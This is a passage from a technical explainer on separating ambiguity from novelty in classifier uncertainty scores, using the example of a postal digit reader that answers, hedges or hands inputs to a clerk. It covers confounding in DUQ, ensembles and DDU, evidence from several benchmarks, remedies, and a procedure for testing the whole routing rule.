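where d_c is the distance from the input's features to the class centre and σ is a length scale. The largest K_c serves as the familiarity of the input. It is close to 1 for a clear 9 and close to 0 for a shoe, but because the exponential falls quickly with distance, it can also be low for a hurried stroke between the centres for 4 and 9.

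Labelling more strokes doesn't remove the effect. DUQ's training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and its loss is lowest when K_c, the image's similarity to class c, equals the share of such images that people label c. The best K_c is therefore 0.5 for a stroke split evenly between two digits and 0.33 for an image split evenly between three. A familiarity threshold of 0.6 would flag both as novel, however many of them the training set contained. A threshold of 0.3 would accept both, along with any unfamiliar input whose similarity to one class is above 0.3.

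Mukhoti and colleagues give a geometric argument that DUQ can flag ambiguous digits as novel, but they did not measure how often it does. DUQ's poor result when choosing queries from the mostly ambiguous pool is indirect evidence. When trained on CIFAR-10, which has few ambiguous images, DUQ detects house numbers as novel with an AUROC of 93.7%, so a standard benchmark would not reveal the problem.

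Hoarau and colleagues include a centre-based method that computes epistemic uncertainty from the distance to the nearest centre and a second score, ambiguity, from the relative distances to all the centres. With centres at −5 and 5, a stroke at 0 is 5 away from both, while a shoe at 10 is 5 away from one and 15 from the other. The relative distances differ, but the distance to the nearest centre is the same, so a rule that checks novelty first will treat both inputs alike. Checking ambiguity first would correct this case, but it would also treat a foreign input equally far from every centre as ambiguous.

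### Ensemble disagreement can rise with ambiguity

Mutual information should be close to zero for the hurried stroke, because every ensemble member should have learned that 4 and 9 are equally likely. But each member learns the odds from a limited number of conflicting labels, so their estimates differ slightly. These small differences affect ambiguous inputs much more than clear ones.

With two labels, let p be the average probability of one label and s² the variance of its log odds between members. When s² is small,

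mutual information ≈ p(1 − p) s² / (2 ln 2)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero for a confident prediction. The same disagreement in log odds therefore produces high mutual information on a stroke and almost none on a clear digit. The table shows exact values for an ensemble of two:

| Input | Members' log odds of 9 | Members' probability of 9 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
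| Clear 9 | 7 and 9 | 0.9991 and 0.9999 | 0.0002 bits |
| Hurried stroke | −1 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| Unfamiliar image | 4 and 12 | 0.98 and above 0.9999 | 0.009 bits |

The members' log odds differ four times as much on the unfamiliar image as on the stroke, but the mutual information is only about a seventeenth as large. A threshold between the two mutual information values would send the stroke, but not the unfamiliar image, to a human.

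Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which the spread of an ensemble's predictions follows label noise more closely than the density of the training data. They also note that the ensemble's members often converge to similar functions, so they disagree little on novel inputs. In an extreme case, Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and found that it was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, and confident far from all the data.

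Methods that imitate an ensemble with less computation can be worse at separating the two scores. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of an image, and found that in nearly all of them the epistemic score was much smaller than the ambiguity score, which it calls epistemic collapse. Separately trained networks showed less of this collapse than methods that get all their variation from one training run. The paper suggests that the single-run methods produce too little variation to represent what the model has not learned, and that some of this uncertainty ends up in the ambiguity score.

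An ensemble's ambiguity score is also hard to interpret when its members disagree. Heiss and colleagues distinguish two cases. In theory, if all members are confident but predict different labels, the input is certainly not ambiguous, whereas if some are confident and others unsure, its ambiguity is unknown. They recommend treating both cases simply as high epistemic uncertainty, which means a rule should ignore the expected entropy whenever the mutual information is high.

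### The wrong responses that follow

Under the rule that hands over novel inputs, hedges on ambiguous ones and answers the rest, confounded scores cause different errors:

| Failure | Scores | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The density model misses a shoe on which softmax entropy happens to be high | Low novelty, high ambiguity | Hedge: "4 or 9" | Every label in the set is wrong |
| A shoe gets the features of an ordinary 7 | Low novelty, low ambiguity | Answer: "7" | A confident error with no warning |
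| A stroke lies between class centres, or ensemble members disagree about it | High novelty | Hand-off | A clerk spends time on it and still has to guess |

If the novelty score also chooses queries, the stroke in the last row wastes a label as well.

Some errors cost much more than others. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, the best response to a novel input is to hand it over, which costs 0.3. Answering it costs 5, which is 4.7 more, and hedging costs 2, which is 1.7 more. The best response to a stroke is to hedge, which costs 0.1. Handing it over costs 0.8 (0.3 for the hand-off and 0.5 for the clerk's wrong guesses), which is 0.7 more. Handing over a clear digit needlessly adds about 0.3.

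In the stream of 10,000 inputs, these figures give the following daily totals:

| Novelty threshold | Strokes handed over | Novel inputs missed | Extra cost if the system hedges on them | Extra cost if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 10 | 324 | 354 |
| Raised | 40 | 100 | 198 | 498 |

Raising the threshold saves money if the missed novel inputs have high entropy and loses money if they have low entropy. Entropy on novel inputs is arbitrary, so a builder can't predict from the digits which will happen, and retraining the same network could reverse the result.

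### What a correlation between the scores shows

The obvious check for confounding is to calculate the correlation between the two scores, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the result. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, points out that some correlation is inevitable. Ambiguous examples are often rarer in the training data, so a model has had less chance to learn about them. According to the paper, the correlation should still be low if the scores work.

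Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a very high correlation between ambiguity and novelty scores. They tested nineteen methods, twelve of which produce a distribution over label probabilities, so their uncertainty can be split into expected entropy (ambiguity) and mutual information (novelty). On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different decomposition gave similar results, and artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower the correlations much.

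They also estimated how much of this was unavoidable by comparing the models' epistemic scores with the entropy of labels from several people, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the decompositions had failed and that the models' two scores measured much the same thing.

Paplhám and colleagues dispute that inference. They calculated true ambiguity and true regret from the human labels in CIFAR-10H and found a rank correlation of 0.87 under the logarithmic loss. Even two perfect scores would therefore be strongly correlated on these images, so a high correlation between estimates could be accurate.

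A simple example shows how the true quantities become correlated. Suppose a network learns from one label per image, never sees that people disagree, and gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95 every time:

| Image | True probabilities | Ambiguity | Regret, logarithmic loss | Regret, if only the label counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 0.07 bits | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.20 bits | 0 |

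The network's overconfidence does the most harm on ambiguous images, so regret rises with ambiguity. A network that had learned the even split would have no regret on the ambiguous image. Overconfidence does no harm when only the chosen label counts, which fits the correlation of only 0.22 that Paplhám and colleagues found on CIFAR-10H under that loss. On each of eight other image sets, training on the full distribution of human labels instead of one label per image lowered the correlation under the logarithmic loss, for example from 0.65 to 0.37 on MiceBone.

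The correlation between a method's two scores was also a poor guide to their quality. The table sets it beside the Pareto gap that Paplhám and colleagues measured for each method (0 is optimal and 1 is random):

| Method on CIFAR-10H | Correlation between its two scores | Pareto gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.06 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| DDU | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| NatPN | −0.63 | 0.28 |

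An evidential network predicts a distribution over label probabilities directly, and NatPN is a density-based method of the same family. The evidential network's scores were almost perfectly correlated, yet they ordered the inputs far better than the others did. (This measures only the ordering. The evidential network's own predictions had the highest regret of the fourteen methods.)

Paplhám and colleagues are right that a high correlation doesn't prove failure, at least on CIFAR-10H. Mucsányi and colleagues' 0.45 limit is also open to doubt, because it relies on the epistemic estimates whose quality is in question. But the reply doesn't show that current methods separate the two quantities well. On two image sets where true risk and regret clearly differ, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using the better estimate alone. Mucsányi and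 colleagues may well be right about the methods, even if correlation is weak evidence for it.

How a network was trained also affects how strongly the ambiguity and novelty scores correlate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

A low correlation does not rule out confounding either. In the stream at the start of this section, the rank correlation between the novelty score and whether a familiar digit is ambiguous is only 0.43, below the level that Mucsányi and colleagues count as inevitable. Yet the detector flags half of the ambiguous digits. Ambiguous digits are rare, so even a large shift in their scores has a modest effect on the correlation. All of these correlations also come from familiar inputs, so they don't show what score a shoe would get.

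### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy depends on the cause. If features have collapsed, the builder needs a network that keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, such as a residual network with spectral normalisation. Switching to one means retraining, which may be impractical for a large pretrained model. Keller and colleagues' novelty score for robot policies avoids that retraining. Compared with an ensemble of two policies, it was up to 44 times faster to set up in each round of fine-tuning and up to 50 times faster to compute. But their method doesn't make the features preserve distances, so collapse remains possible.

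If both scores come from the same label probabilities, it can help to compute them from different parts of the system instead. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend combining softmax entropy with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class. The correlation between these two scores was 0.15. The distance detected foreign images better than any other score in the benchmark and was unrelated to disagreement between human labellers.

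Mahalanobis distance led that detection test partly because Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on photographs with the same kinds and degree of damage, such as noise and blur, as those in the test. Its lead disappeared when the damage was one step more severe. DDU, which also uses feature distances but had no such examples, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. Detecting slightly damaged photographs of familiar objects is a different task from detecting shoes among digits, but DDU's result shows that one of two separate scores can still be poor. Mahalanobis distance also couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, so it can't replace the ambiguity score.

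An ensemble of separately trained networks needs more compute than the other options, but *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* found that ensembles had the least confounded scores on most tasks. The paper suggests dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, when an ensemble would take too much compute. *Not Just How Much, But Where* cites work that also ranks ensembles first, but no method in that work both measured each uncertainty consistently and kept it from affecting the other score.

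A builder who already has an ensemble can change the formula without retraining. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared epistemic scores derived from different losses. Mutual information was the best at detecting foreign inputs, despite theoretical criticism of it. For active learning, a score that counts only disagreement about the most probable label did consistently better. If two members put the probability that a stroke is a 9 at 0.55 and 0.75, this score is zero, while the mutual information is 0.03 bits. But it also misses an unfamiliar input if all members prefer the same label.

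Several human labels per image would give the network a better estimate of ambiguity and reduce the overconfidence that links regret to ambiguity. Labelling costs rise in proportion, so builders may want to buy extra labels only for images that people find hard. Adding ambiguous images to the training set stops the density model from treating them as novel, but too many can make clear digits look novel instead, as the one-feature example showed.

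The cheapest remedy leaves the scores alone and sets a separate novelty threshold for inputs with high entropy. In the example stream, the builder could keep the original threshold for low-entropy inputs, where it flags 1% of familiar digits, and use the raised one for high-entropy inputs, where it flags 5%. If half of the novel inputs have high entropy, the daily results are:

| Novelty threshold | False alarms | Novel inputs caught | Extra cost |
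|---|---|---|---|
| Original for all inputs | 490 | 190 | 339 |
| Raised for all inputs | 40 | 100 | 348 |
| Raised only for high entropy | 130 | 145 | 164 |

Separate thresholds halve the extra cost because they allow more misses only where the system will hedge instead of answering. They need no new labels, but they need more held-out data. A random sample of 1,000 familiar inputs contains only about 80 ambiguous ones, so the builder would need about 12,000 familiar inputs to set the high-entropy threshold as precisely as 1,000 would set a single threshold. However, the system now misses 50 high-entropy novel inputs a day and gives each a set of labels that are all wrong.

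## Testing the rule before relying on it

A system that answers "4 or 9" to a photograph of a shoe gives no sign of the error. To find out how often this happens, the builder has to run the complete rule on inputs that people have already sorted into clear, ambiguous and novel. Researchers rarely do this. They usually test uncertainty scores by out-of-distribution detection or selective prediction, and a rule can do well on both while choosing the wrong action for many inputs.

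### What the usual tests miss

The familiar images in an out-of-distribution test usually come from a curated set, which contains very few ambiguous ones. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 images with the highest softmax entropy among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set, and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. The others were either malformed or clear digits that the network had difficulty classifying. If those 18 were the only ambiguous images, ranking them all as more novel than every out-of-distribution image would lower a novelty score's AUROC by less than 0.2 percentage points.

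Weiss and colleagues therefore tested 16 detectors on each kind of difficult input separately. They trained the classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images, so that the ambiguous test images would not also be novel. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors against ordinary test images:

| Score | Ambiguous digits | Clothing shown to a digit classifier | Digits shown to a clothing classifier |
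|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 97% | 79% | 74% |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 84% | 88% | 70% |
| Mahalanobis distance of features | 31% | 98% | 95% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 62% | 100% | 49% |

For a novelty score, the ideal figure in the first column is 50%, because the score should not respond to ambiguity. Mutual information is well above 50%, while Mahalanobis distance is well below it because it usually rated ambiguous digits as more familiar than clear ones, as DDU's density did in the experiments of Steger and colleagues. The last row shows why testing with a single foreign set is not enough. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, detected clothing among digits almost perfectly but was no better than chance at detecting digits among clothing.

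In a selective-prediction test, the builder rejects the inputs with the highest scores and measures the error rate on the rest. A rejection counts as a success if it removes an error, whatever happens to the input afterwards. The hurried stroke and the unfamiliar handwriting are equally risky, so rejecting either one counts the same in this test, even though a clerk who sees only the digit can help only with the unfamiliar handwriting.

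Running several standard tests may not settle which rule is better, because the tests can contradict each other. In an example from Franc and colleagues, three rules tested on synthetic data had AUROC scores of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.76. OSCR, which also takes account of whether the accepted familiar inputs get the right label, reversed the order, with scores of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86. Franc and colleagues recommend fixing the shares of familiar and foreign inputs that a system may accept, then comparing error rates on the familiar inputs it accepts. This is closer to what a builder needs to know, but it still treats all rejections alike.

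### How the ranking of methods depends on the test

Paplhám and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark of fourteen methods, including DDU, shows how much the choice of test matters. It uses CIFAR-10H, the APPA-REAL faces and eight real datasets from the DCIC collection, which cover subjects such as plankton, microscopy and tree species. It treats the share of annotators who chose each label as that label's true probability.

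For the regret test, Paplhám and colleagues rejected images in order of each method's epistemic score and averaged the regret of the remaining images over all acceptance rates. They scaled the result so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

The table shows how closely the regret test agreed with the other tests on which methods were best. A rank correlation of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings:

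| Regret test compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting foreign images that resemble the familiar ones | 0.18 | 0.21 for all foreign images | 0.64 |
| Detecting other foreign images | 0.04 | 0.21 for all foreign images | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| The regret test with another training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

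The last row matters because a ranking that changed with every training run could not agree consistently with any other ranking. Three DCIC datasets had rankings that unstable, and the medians exclude them. With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not reliably different from zero, so the figures of 0.18 and 0.04 don't prove that the tests are unrelated, but they do rule out agreement close enough for a builder to use one test in place of the other.

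DDU illustrates the disagreement well:

| | AUROC on foreign images | Rank | Regret score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 93.5% | 1st of 14 | 0.44 | 5th of 14 |
| DCIC (mean) | 92.1% | 1st of 15 | 0.95 | 14th of 15 |
| APPA-REAL | 22.3% | 14th of 14 | 1.13 | 14th of 14 |

Where the benchmark has two groups of foreign images, this table uses the less similar group. On the DCIC datasets, DDU was the best method for detecting images from another dataset but almost useless for finding familiar images that the model had learned badly. This is a serious fault if the builder treats a low novelty score as evidence that the model will answer correctly, but not if the builder only wants DDU to catch foreign images.

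The results on faces are harder to excuse, since an AUROC of 22.3% means that DDU usually rated photographs of places and objects as more familiar than faces. The small training set may be part of the cause. It averages about 41 faces per age (4,113 faces for 101 possible ages), which is probably too few to fit a separate Gaussian to most ages.

The benchmark also contradicts Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that density chooses better queries than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10. When Paplhám and colleagues used DDU's two scores to choose images from the same dataset, the networks averaged 67.3% accuracy with density and 73.3% with softmax entropy. The reason may be that they queried 1,000 images at a time instead of 500, since larger batches may contain more redundant images, but this is a guess. Density's advantage in active learning is therefore less certain than the original experiments suggested,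 even on clean photographs.

The ranking of methods also depends on the loss. In the regret test on CIFAR-10H, evidential networks came first under the logarithmic loss but thirteenth under the Brier loss, the squared error of the probabilities. DDU came first when only the chosen label counted. Hofman and colleagues found a similar dependence in selective prediction, where an uncertainty score should ideally derive from the same loss that the test uses. A post office that only cares about wrong digits should therefore compare methods by how many digits they get wrong, even if a benchmark used the logarithmic loss.

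### The Pareto gap

A builder with separate estimates of ambiguity and regret can trade one against the other, and the *Pareto gap* measures how good the resulting trade-offs are. Every rule that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest has a coverage (the share it accepts) and an average risk and average regret on the accepted inputs. For a rule that uses the true ambiguity and regret, Paplhám and colleagues' theorem about weighted sums identifies the combinations of coverage, risk and regret in which none of the three can be improved without making another worse.

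For each of these optimal combinations, they found the closest one that a method could reach with any weighted sum of its two estimates. The distance between the two counts only the respects in which the method is worse. Suppose an optimal rule accepts 80% of inputs and reduces risk to 40% and regret to 30% of their original levels. If the closest available rule also accepts 80% but leaves 50% of the risk and 30% of the regret, the distance is 0.1. The Pareto gap is the average distance, scaled so that an optimal method scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

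On most of the datasets, the gap can't show whether two estimates are better than one, because ranking the images by risk or by regret gives nearly the same order. The correlation between risk and regret on CIFAR-10H was 0.99, so a single perfect score would have been almost optimal for every trade-off. Two DCIC datasets are more informative because their correlations were lower, at 0.50 for Pig and 0.52 for Treeversity#6. Adding a method's second estimate narrowed the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, and the median gaps were still 0.40 and 0.28.

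If anything, these figures are too favourable, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on the test images. They are strong evidence that current methods don't separate ambiguity from regret well on familiar inputs. They provide little evidence about a rule that uses density to hand images of shoes over to a human, because the calculation includes no foreign images and allows only one way to decline.

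### What repeated labels can and cannot show

These regret figures all depend on human labels being a good guide to the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H is about as careful a reference as a builder could hope for. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They showed an obvious image after every 20 others and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of the obvious ones right. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, a 2021 study of human labelling errors, notes that such controls kept mistakes from outweighing real uncertainty.

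Ordinary labelling projects usually have far more errors and far fewer annotators per image, according to *CROWDLAB* (2022), which describes a method for combining several people's labels. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), the paper that introduced the DCIC collection, traces disagreement both to mistakes and to different readings of the task, but label counts don't distinguish between the two. If two careless clicks out of fifty land on different wrong digits, a clear 7 appears to have an ambiguity of 0.28 bits.

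A test with few labels per image makes models look worse on ambiguous inputs than they are. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The model's true regret is zero, but five annotators can't split evenly, so the measured regret is never zero and averages 0.17 bits. With fifty annotators the average falls to about 0.015 bits. The error doesn't arise on digits that everyone reads the same way.

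Even careful annotators can only report what they see. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), a study of how hard images are to classify, describes a CIFAR-10H photograph of a deer on which people disagreed so much that their labels did not recover the right answer. The image is ambiguous, but a sharper photograph of the same deer would probably have settled the question. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree, so a builder can't use these labels to find out whether clerks with the whole envelope would disagree too.

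Disagreement between annotators can't identify novelty. The CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose one of ten labels for each image. If people had to label a picture of a shoe as a digit, they would probably choose different digits, which would make the picture look ambiguous. In specialised fields, disagreement can also mean that the annotators lack the necessary knowledge.

A builder can reduce these problems when collecting labels:

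- Include a "none of these" option, so that novel inputs don't pass for ambiguous ones.
- Show some images twice to the same person, because a careless click is unlikely to recur.
- Ask annotators for their second choice and how likely it is. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected probabilities in this way, along with the labels that people considered impossible.

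### Building the test

The following procedure tests the whole rule instead of one score at a time:

1. Collect clear, ambiguous and novel inputs, and keep them out of training, calibration and threshold setting.
2. Divide the novel inputs into those that resemble the training data, such as handwritten letters, and those that don't, such as shoes.
3. Run the exact network that will go into service, and record the response to every input.
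4. Tabulate the true kind of input against the response, and scale each row to the number of such inputs expected in use.
5. Calculate the coverage, the error rate on answered familiar inputs, the number of novel inputs answered, and the human time spent on inputs that humans cannot settle.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a single combined score and with random routing, giving each the same number of answers, hedged outputs and hand-offs.

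Finding enough ambiguous inputs is usually the hardest part. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* identified only 886 images with an entropy of at least 0.25 among the 10,000 in CIFAR-10H. Three or four dissenting annotators out of fifty can produce that much entropy. A builder may have to search recorded inputs for cases on which people disagree, or generate some.

Generated images need checking. Weiss and colleagues criticise the ambiguous digits of Mukhoti and colleagues because an uncertainty score helped to select them, which could favour similar scores in a test. They also found that 37% of these images had unambiguous labels. Their method trains a separate generator on each pair of digits and takes images from the region between the two. This avoids the circularity, but some of the images still look like ordinary digits, and Weiss and colleagues did not test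 how people read them.

The training set also affects what a test on ambiguous images measures. When Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers with their ambiguous digits, the two most probable labels were the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous test images, compared with 32% without such training images. *Mnist-Ambiguous* (Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, 2022), the notes to the released images, therefore recommends training on a mix of ordinary and ambiguous digits to study ambiguity alone. A builder whose real training set has no ambiguous digits should still test the system as it is, but should not attribute errors to the ambiguity score when novelty may have caused them.

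Novel images also need a control, because a detector may respond to an image's source instead of its content. Paplhám and colleagues' novel inputs for APPA-REAL were drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had found in web images. A simple classifier distinguished these from the familiar faces with an AUROC of 98.3%. But it also distinguished the familiar faces from ordinary human faces taken from the same web source, with an AUROC of 93.6%, so much of the difference between the novel and familiar images was probably style. If a digit test uses shoes as novel inputs and their images come from a different scanner, the builder should add some clear digits from that scanner and check that the system still answers on them.

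The builder should measure the human time in step 5 by giving the ambiguous inputs to the people who would receive them in practice, along with whatever else they would normally see. If a clerk can resolve an ambiguous stroke from the rest of the postcode, it shouldn't be counted among the inputs that humans cannot settle.

### An illustrative result

The figures below are invented to show how to read such a test. They describe 10,000 inputs to a digit reader that hands over an input when its novelty is high, hedges when only its ambiguity is high and otherwise answers:

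| True kind | Inputs | Answered | Hedged | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 9,000 | 8,730 | 180 | 90 |
| Ambiguous digit | 800 | 120 | 600 | 80 |
| Novel, similar to digits | 120 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Novel, unlike digits | 80 | 2 | 2 | 76 |

The rule hands over 95% of the shoes and blank pages but only half of the handwritten letters. A test that used only shoes would miss the weakness on letters. The second row shows some confounding of ambiguity with novelty, since the rule hands over 10% of ambiguous digits but only 1% of clear ones.

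To compare rules, suppose that the system gets 0.5% of the clear digits it answers wrong, half of the ambiguous ones and all of the novel inputs. The clerk takes a minute per hand-off, can recognise novel inputs and has to guess at ambiguous digits. The last row of the next table uses the illustrative costs from earlier sections:

| | Two thresholds | One combined score | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
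| Coverage | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Error rate on answered familiar inputs | 1.2% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Novel inputs answered | 44 | 44 | 178 |
| Novel inputs hedged | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| Minutes spent on ambiguous digits | 80 | 190 | 24 |
| Total cost | 573 | 728 | 1,500 |

The combined score would do better than the two thresholds on a selective-prediction test, because it makes 143 errors on the inputs it answers, against their 148. But its total cost is 27% higher, because it hands over many ambiguous digits and hedges on many novel inputs. Random routing wastes the least time on ambiguous digits only because nearly everything it hands over is a clear digit, so that row means little without the others.

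If the office could not hedge and sent every declined input to the clerk, both rules would cost about 995. In this example, the second threshold helps only because the office can respond differently to the two kinds of doubt. If the clerk could settle every ambiguous digit, handing them over would be less wasteful, and the saving would fall from 155 to 100.

A second threshold is justified if it gives a lower total cost than a properly tuned combined score on inputs not used to set either rule. The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. The rules in the example hand over 10% and 24% of ambiguous digits. In a test of 20 such digits, a difference of two hand-offs against five could easily be luck, but 40 against 95 in a test of 400 could not. The builder should then recalculate the totals with different costs and a different share of novel inputs, since both are usually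 guesses. If a plausible change reverses the result, the simpler rule is the better choice until there is more data.

Sometimes the test gives a reason to improve a score before adding any threshold. In the example, answering 42 letters as if they were digits adds a penalty of 210, more than a third of the total for the two-threshold rule. The system answers just as many letters when it uses the combined score. A network that represented letters differently from digits could reduce the total penalty by more than the second threshold does.
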